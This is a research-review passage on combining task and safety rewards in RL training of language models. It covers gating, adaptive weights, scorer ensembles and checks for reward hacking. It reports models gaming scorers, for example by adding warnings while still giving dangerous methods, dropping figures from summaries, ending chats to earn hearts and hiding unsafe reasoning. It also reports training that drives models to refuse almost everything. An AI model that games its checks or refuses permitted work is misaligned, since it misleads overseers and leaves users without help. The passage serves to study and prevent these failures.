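Li and colleagues propose the gate described earlier, with correctness as the anchor. When λ, the weight on brevity, is 1, a long correct answer earns half as much as a short one. If all eight responses are wrong, they all earn 0, even the short ones. Unlike the minimum rule, the gate rewards long correct solutions, so the model can first learn to solve a problem and later learn to shorten the solution.

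In the simplified model, training under the gate always ends in solving if ρ is above 0 and η is below 1, from any start and for any positive λ. On the language models with the brevity reward, the gate gave a pass@4 of 0.453 and 0.581, three to five points below training on correctness alone. Responses were 33% and 44% shorter. The 1.7B model's single-attempt accuracy stayed between 25% and 28% as λ varied from 0.25 to 4.

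The gate also worked on programming problems, where the side reward went to programs that ran quickly or, in a harsher version, to programs that exited almost immediately. In the harsher version, 91% of the 4B model's programs exited within three milliseconds when it was trained with an equal sum, and its pass@4 fell to 0.108. With the gate, its pass@4 was 0.585, compared with 0.593 for correctness alone. This test did not include the minimum rule.

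The designer has to choose which reward is the anchor. When the choice isn't obvious, Li and colleagues suggest training the same starting model on each reward alone for 300 steps, measuring how far it drifts per token, and choosing the reward that caused the least drift. They reason that the original model almost never uses a shortcut such as always giving the same negative number, so learning one takes the model far from where it began.

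Drift has to be measured on text written by the newly trained model, because the original model's text would rarely contain the shortcut. By this measure, the side rewards caused between 2.8 and 23 times as much drift as correctness did, and the test selected correctness in every case.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that a reward can cause little drift and still not be what the designer wants. The method also assumes that one reward should take priority, and the theorem covers only the case of two rewards, each either 0 or 1. On the Llama models with the brevity reward, the gate reached 66% and 63% accuracy, only slightly better than the minimum rule.

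### Adjusting the weights during training

Another possible remedy is to keep the sum but change its weights during training. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* tests this on the failure described earlier, in which the combined reward rose while accuracy fell. The model in that experiment wrote short answers even though the length reward gave full marks to anything up to 2,800 tokens.

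Training with fixed equal weights lowered the model's average accuracy on three sets of competition and textbook problems from 55.9% to 37.5%. With the same rewards and weights, accuracy fell only to 52.5% under GDPO and 54.3% under PPO, so the algorithm accounted for much of the drop.

The proposed remedy, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), recalculates each reward's weight from three factors:

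- shortfall: softplus(5 × (average over all rewards − this reward's average))
- volatility: 1 + this reward's standard deviation / its average
- progress: softplus(−5 × the latest change in this reward's average)

Softplus, log(1 + eˣ), turns any number x into a positive number that rises with x. AMRP multiplies the three factors, then scales the results so that the weights average 1. A reward gets a large weight if it lags behind the others, varies a lot or has stopped improving.

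Suppose 25% of answers are correct, 95% have the right format and 95% are within the length limit, and none of these rates has changed recently. The weights are then about 2.73 for correctness and 0.14 for each of the others. A wrong answer that meets the format and length requirements now earns 0.27 instead of 2, while a correct answer that fails both requirements earns 2.73.

AMRP raised average accuracy from 37.5% to 60.7%, compared with 45.9% for fixed weights that gave correctness twice the weight of the others. Format scores fell from 94% to 70% and length scores from 94% to 69%, partly because harder problems led to longer solutions that hit the limit. The average of the three scores therefore fell, so AMRP looks better only if accuracy matters most. The main results come from single training runs, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

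Changing the weights can't help in a group where every answer is wrong, because GRPO's division cancels the weights. This may be why adjusting them worked here but lowering them mostly failed for Li and colleagues. The model here could already solve more than half the test problems before training, so many of its groups would have contained a correct answer.

### What carries over to safety

Neither study's main tests used a safety reward. Their side rewards were for things like brevity, speed, format and citations, and *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* leaves safety-oriented training to future work. But safety rewards could cause the same trouble, because they are also often easy to earn without doing the task. A robot can stand still, and a language model can refuse, as Qwen3-4B did 96.6% of the time when safety was its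 only reward.

Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, used GRPO to train a small model that reasons before it answers. They mixed harmless prompts with harmful ones to keep it from refusing everything. On harmful prompts, the reward added a score for a safe answer to a capped score for considering harmful ideas in the reasoning. They hoped the second score would help the model tell dangerous requests from innocent ones. The safety of the answers levelled off early, while the reasoning became steadily more harmful and answers to harmless prompts became less helpful. Training was more stable when each score applied only to the part of the response it measured.

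Sometimes refusing earns the most reward. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a reward that gives 2 for refusing an ambiguous request and 0.5 for answering it, whatever the answer contains. A revised reward gives −0.2 for refusing, which removes the incentive to refuse.

In other cases, training favours refusal because its reward is certain. Bottman and Oblomkov also tested a model that could either answer a school maths problem or say "I don't know" for a sure reward. The model answered about 70% of problems correctly at the start, so by their comparison, saying "I don't know" gives a higher average reward when its reward is more than 0.7 times that for a correct answer. Refusing a request similarly brings a sure reward, whereas an attempt at a helpful answer may be dangerous and earn little.

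A low reward for refusing may not discourage refusals under GRPO. With the product rule that Yuan and colleagues describe, a bare refusal might earn 0.1 and a dangerous answer 0. If a group contains two refusals and six dangerous answers, each refusal gets an advantage of 1.73, the same as if refusals earned 1. The low score discourages refusing only when the group also contains a safe and helpful answer. This is a good reason to show the model examples of such answers before reinforcement learning, so that it sometimes writes them during training.

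The minimum rule's failure with brevity may not carry over directly to safety. Very short answers occasionally earned both rewards because a guess is sometimes correct, but refusing a harmless request never completes the task. If a refusal's task score is exactly 0, the minimum rule gives it a reward of 0, so training has no occasional successes to reinforce. But if a helpfulness model scores refusals slightly above 0, GRPO can again turn that small difference into a large advantage over dangerous answers.

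Adaptive weights carry a different risk. In the AMRP example, a score that had reached 95% got a weight of only 0.14. If that score were for safety, training would do little to fix the remaining 5% of responses, which might be the most dangerous ones.

A gate with safety as the anchor gives dangerous answers no reward, but it rewards refusals. With λ at 1, a refusal earns 0.5 and a safe, helpful answer earns 1, so attempting to help has the higher expected reward only if the attempt is safe more than half the time. With λ at 4, a refusal earns 1 / (1 + 4), or 0.2, and the threshold falls to one in five. λ hardly mattered in the maths experiments, but here it sets how much risk of a dangerous answer is worth taking to avoid a refusal.

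## How agents exploit a safety term, and how to check for it

In the maths experiments, a program could check exactly whether an answer was correct or short, so the failures came from how the two rewards were combined. Safety is harder to measure, so the designer usually has to train on a proxy reward, a measurable score that stands in for what they want. This makes reward hacking possible.

### When two rewards disagree

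Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a pair of rewards hackable if they rank some two policies in opposite orders. In symbols, there are policies π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Here J₁ is a policy's expected return on the proxy, and J₂ is its expected return on the true reward, which reflects what the designer wants.

In one example, a household robot can clean the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, but the proxy reward counts only the attic.

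| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the attic | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the bedroom and the kitchen | 0 | 2 |

A robot that switched from the second policy to the first would raise its proxy reward but leave the house dirtier, so the pair of reward functions is hackable.

If the proxy rewards cleaning both the attic and the bedroom, the problem disappears for robots that always clean the same rooms, but it returns if robots can choose rooms at random. A robot that cleans only the attic scores 1 on both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times in ten scores 0.9 on the proxy but 1.9 on the true reward.

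Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all policies, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same return. Considering only policies close to the best under the proxy doesn't help. A task reward that leaves out safety is therefore almost always hackable, and so is a weighted sum whose weight is slightly wrong.

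Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is very strict. A reward for washing dishes counts as hackable if some policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, although no dishwashing robot is likely to find that policy. They also say that a hackable pair doesn't guarantee hacking, citing a 2022 study by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt in which training on deliberately flawed proxies led to hacking in five of nine settings. Hacking can also begin suddenly after the proxy and the true reward have risen together for a long time.

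*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more practical definition of reward hacking, which compares the trained policy with a base policy, such as typical human driving. The proxy must correlate with the true reward in the situations the base policy reaches, and hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In the paper's traffic example, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes as long as people drive normally, but a policy trained to raise the average speed led to longer commutes than human drivers did.

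### Collecting a bonus in a loop

The circling bicycle in Randløv and Alstrøm's *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998) is the classic case of a bonus that an agent can collect repeatedly. A safety term can have the same fault. Suppose the delivery robot receives 0.5 each time it moves out of someone's way but no penalty for getting in the way. It can collect 5 by approaching the same person and dodging ten times. A penalty for each step spent close to a person avoids this, because every extra approach adds to the total penalty.

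A designer who wants to keep a bonus can limit how often it pays. Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh (2021), in *ELLA*, trained agents to follow instructions in a grid world, such as putting a ball next to a box. The agents earned a bonus for relevant subtasks, such as going to the ball, but only once per subtask in each episode. (They describe the bicycle as circling its goal, but in the passage that Klassen quotes, it circled its starting point.)

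When the agent completes the whole instruction, ELLA also cancels the bonuses by reducing the final reward. For example, if γ is 0.9 and the agent earns a bonus of 1 at step 2 and succeeds at step 5, ELLA subtracts 0.9⁻³, or about 1.37. Discounted back three steps, 1.37 is worth 1, which exactly cancels the bonus. An agent that fails keeps its bonuses, so they have to be small compared with the reward for finishing.

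### Avoiding the task to avoid the penalty

The SafeLife agents that stopped removing patterns and the Qwen model that refused almost everything, both described earlier, are clear cases of inaction. A model can also avoid only the risky part of its task, which is harder to notice.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained a language model to summarise news articles, using a reward model that judged whether the article supported the summary. The summaries quickly became shorter, and fewer of them contained numbers. A summary without figures can't get a figure wrong, so the language model increased its reward by leaving information out. Counting refusals would not have detected this, because the language model still wrote a summary every time.

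### Satisfying the scorer without being safe

Skalse and colleagues mention a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead moved between the object and the camera, and the reward model wrongly scored this as a grasp. A delivery robot that measures its clearance with a camera could similarly improve its safety score by pointing the camera away from people. Language models also exploit safety scores, and some have done so by telling people to see a therapist or lawyer, which made their answers seem harmless.

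Users of Meta's chatbot can mark a response with a heart, and about one response in a thousand gets one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict these hearts, then used it alongside a helpfulness reward and a safety reward to train a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. They kept the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and tried three weights on hearts. Each resulting model then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

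| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Responses containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% | – |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

(The smaller gain in hearts is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 19%.)

People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. The model with the highest weight on hearts started ending conversations for no reason. When one user typed gibberish several times, it repeatedly said goodbye. Both models trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Han and colleagues report visible hacking only at the highest weight, but more than half of the rise in goodbyes had already happened at a weight of 0.1.

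The model exploited the prediction of hearts, not the safety reward, but the case shows that other rewards may do little to stop an exploit. Saying goodbye is harmless, so a safety scorer should not penalize it. The helpfulness reward might have penalized it, but each reward had its own set of prompts, and only the predicted hearts counted on the prompts for hearts.

The heart reward also conflicted directly with safety. Users rarely give hearts to refusals, even proper ones, so the reward model gave some proper refusals low scores. Filtering its training data hardly helped, and Han and colleagues relied on the safety reward to compensate. Safety scores still fell at both weights. They write in their introduction that training maintained helpfulness and safety, but their results contradict this. They suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, instead of mixing the rewards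 linearly, but did not test this.

### Does the minimum rule resist hacking?

The minimum rule stops the agent from making up for a low safety score by inflating its task score, but the agent can still inflate the safety score itself. The table uses invented numbers to show an answer that contains a dangerous detail and three ways to change the answer.

| Change | Task score | Safety score | True safety | Equal sum | Minimum |
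|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Pad the answer to impress the task scorer | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Remove the dangerous detail | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| Keep the detail and add a warning | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.7 |

The weighted sum scores padding the answer higher than removing the detail, and the minimum rule corrects that. But both rules rank the warning first, because it raises the safety score as much as removing the detail does, without lowering the task score.

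The minimum rule may make this exploit more likely. While the safety score is the lowest term, training rewards only changes that raise it, so the safety scorer's mistakes largely determine what the model learns. A weighted sum would also reward progress on the task.

Even random scoring errors can make the highest-scoring answer look safer than it is. Suppose a model writes several equally safe answers, and the scorer's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. On average, the highest-scoring of 4 answers will look about 0.10 safer than it is, and the highest-scoring of 100 will look about 0.25 safer. Training that optimizes harder for a high score therefore selects more strongly for these errors.

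### Taking the lowest of several scores

If one safety scorer makes mistakes, a designer can use several and take the lowest score. For example, if three scorers give an answer 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, its safety score is 0.3. This minimum differs from min(task, safety) because all the scorers measure the same thing.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, explain that the lowest score from a group of scorers is not too high as long as at least one of them does not overrate the answer. How often that holds depends on whether the scorers make the same mistakes. If each of five scorers misses 10% of unsafe answers and their mistakes are independent, all five miss only one unsafe answer in 100,000. If they all miss the same answers, the group misses 10%.

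Extra scorers also add false alarms. If each of the five scorers gives a low score to 5% of safe answers, and these mistakes are independent, about 23% of safe answers get a low score from at least one.

Coste and colleagues tested the idea on reward models for general response quality. They used a model with 7 billion parameters instead of human judges to label the training data and grade the results. They trained five much smaller reward models on its labels, each with a different random seed. In some runs they reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between people.

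In one test, the language model wrote up to 12,500 responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of responses grew, the true score never fell when the reward was the lowest of the five scores, but it did fall when the reward was their average and the labels were noisy. The final result was up to about 75% better than with a single reward model when the labels were noisy, and up to about 30% better when they were clean.

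In reinforcement learning, Coste and colleagues found that taking the lowest score from several reward models reduced hacking, and that adding a small penalty for drifting from the original model ended it. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as large, which noticeably worsened the responses.

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion using comparisons made by people. They trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds and turned each into five reward models. On familiar data, all 25 were about equally accurate. But when two reward models built on different language models each picked the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time.

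That variety made groups of reward models more useful. On a summarising task, responses chosen by a single reward model beat the original model's 85.3% of the time. Averaging the scores of five reward models raised this to 87.3% when all five were built on the same language model, and to 90% when they were built on different ones. Eisenstein and colleagues also tried using the lowest score in the group. This was worse overall than the alternatives, although it slightly beat the average when the reward models were small.

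Some exploits received too high a score from every reward model in the group. About 8% of the responses in the human comparisons were lists, and people did not favour them, but after training for helpfulness, roughly half of the model's responses were lists. On the summarising task, the summaries doubled in length. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that training can lead a model to produce responses very different from those the reward models were trained on, and the reward models may then all make the same error. If they all score a response too high, taking the lowest score does not correct the error.

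The source of the labels may explain much of the difference between the two studies. Coste and colleagues used the same large model to write the labels and to grade the results, so if it was biased toward lists, lists would have counted as good answers. Human safety labels can have similar biases, and every scorer trained on those labels may learn them.

The scorers also need a common zero, because comparisons determine only the differences between a reward model's scores. Suppose one scorer gives answers A and B 2 and 1, while another gives them 5 and 6. The lowest scores are 2 and 1, so the second scorer has no influence even though it prefers B. If we centre each scorer's results on zero, the lowest score for both answers is −0.5, so A no longer has an advantage. Eisenstein and colleagues addressed this by training reward models so that the two scores in each comparison add up to roughly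 zero.

More recent work has tried to make groups of scorers need less computing power or to make their members more varied. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes groups whose members share one large network and differ only in the final layer, groups that add a small trainable module for each member, and a method that averages the members' parameters into one model. Sharing a network saves computing power, but it also makes shared mistakes more likely if Eisenstein and colleagues are right about the value of separate training.

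Another option is to correct the reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that the best policy under its repaired reward does at least as well as the base policy. This rules out hacking as *Correlated Proxies* defines it, but not under the stricter definition of Skalse and colleagues.

### Whether the scorer should read the model's reasoning

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the designer has to decide whether the safety scorer should read that reasoning too, as the Qwen team's guard model did. There is a case for including it when users can see it, because workable instructions for a crime are as dangerous there as in the answer.

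A model that loses reward for unsafe reasoning may learn to hide its unsafe plans instead of giving them up, so people who read the reasoning would no longer notice them. OpenAI's graders do not see the model's reasoning, according to its September 2026 post on safety cases for training. A separate monitor can still read the reasoning, as long as its findings go to people and not into the reward. A filter can also remove dangerous reasoning before users see it.

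### Five checks

The combined reward rises in each of these exploits, so a designer who watches only that number will think training is going well. Five checks can reveal the exploits.

1. Before training, write a few outcomes by hand, score them with the real scorers and rank them. They should include a safe success, a harmful success, doing nothing, and repeating any action that earns a bonus. A wrong order reveals a fault in the rule, such as a bad weight, mismatched scales or a profitable loop. (The indifference test extends this to gambles.)
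2. During training, log the task score and the safety score separately. This reveals compensation, where one score rises enough to hide a fall in the other.
3. Under the minimum rule, record how often each term is the lower, binding one. A term that never binds has no effect, often because the scales don't match. A term that nearly always binds shows which scorer is under the most pressure.
4. Train the same starting model on the task reward alone and on the safety reward alone. If the combined run behaves like the safety-only run, the agent is avoiding the task. If it behaves like the task-only run, the safety term is too weak.
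5. Judge the results with a scorer that played no part in training. This reveals whether the agent has learned to fool the training scorer.

The outside judge should also be trained on different data. Eisenstein and colleagues used two judges, a large reward model trained on the same human comparisons as the training rewards and a general language model not trained on those comparisons. The second judge revealed more hacking. The Qwen team likewise did not use its own guard model as a judge.

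Suppose a designer plans to train a chatbot under the minimum rule, with task and safety scores between 0 and 1. The designer first scores three handwritten responses to a risky question. A safe and useful answer gets min(0.8, 0.9) = 0.8, a refusal gets min(0.2, 1.0) = 0.2, and a dangerous answer gets min(0.9, 0.1) = 0.1. These rewards rank the responses correctly, so the designer starts training. The table shows the training log, with invented numbers.

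| Run | Task score | Safety score | Average reward | Safety binds | Outside judge's safety score | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined, step 0 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 85% | 0.41 | 3% |
| Combined, step 300 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 68% | 0.55 | 5% |
| Combined, step 600 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 24% | 0.43 | 6% |
| Task only, step 600 | 0.85 | 0.35 | – | – | 0.36 | 1% |
| Safety only, step 600 | 0.22 | 0.97 | – | – | 0.96 | 94% |

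The average reward rises throughout. The separate scores also look good, since safety nearly doubles while the task score drops by only 0.05. The comparison runs rule out mass refusal, because the combined model refuses 6% of prompts, compared with 94% for the safety-only model.

Safety was the lower, and therefore binding, score for 85% of responses at the start and 68% at step 300, so for much of the run the model gained reward mainly by raising its safety score. This suggests checking the safety scorer for weaknesses, since training would have rewarded responses that exploited them.

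The outside judge's scores indicate that the model probably did exploit the training scorer. Up to step 300, the two safety scores rise together and stay within 0.03 of each other. By step 600, the training scorer's score has risen by another 0.20 while the outside judge's has fallen by 0.12, leaving the model hardly safer than at the start. If each score comes from 500 responses, a fall of that size is unlikely to be due to chance.

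The outside judge could be wrong, so the designer reads the responses on which the two scorers disagree most. Suppose most of them open with a long warning and then give the dangerous method anyway. The designer writes such an answer by hand, and it gets min(0.9, 0.65) = 0.65, far more than a refusal gets. The first check missed this because nobody had thought to put that kind of answer on the list.

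The designer adds the answer to the list, retrains the safety scorer until that answer earns less than a refusal, and restarts from the model saved at step 300. The designer should keep the outside judge's scores out of the retraining, or the judge will start to share the safety scorer's mistakes.
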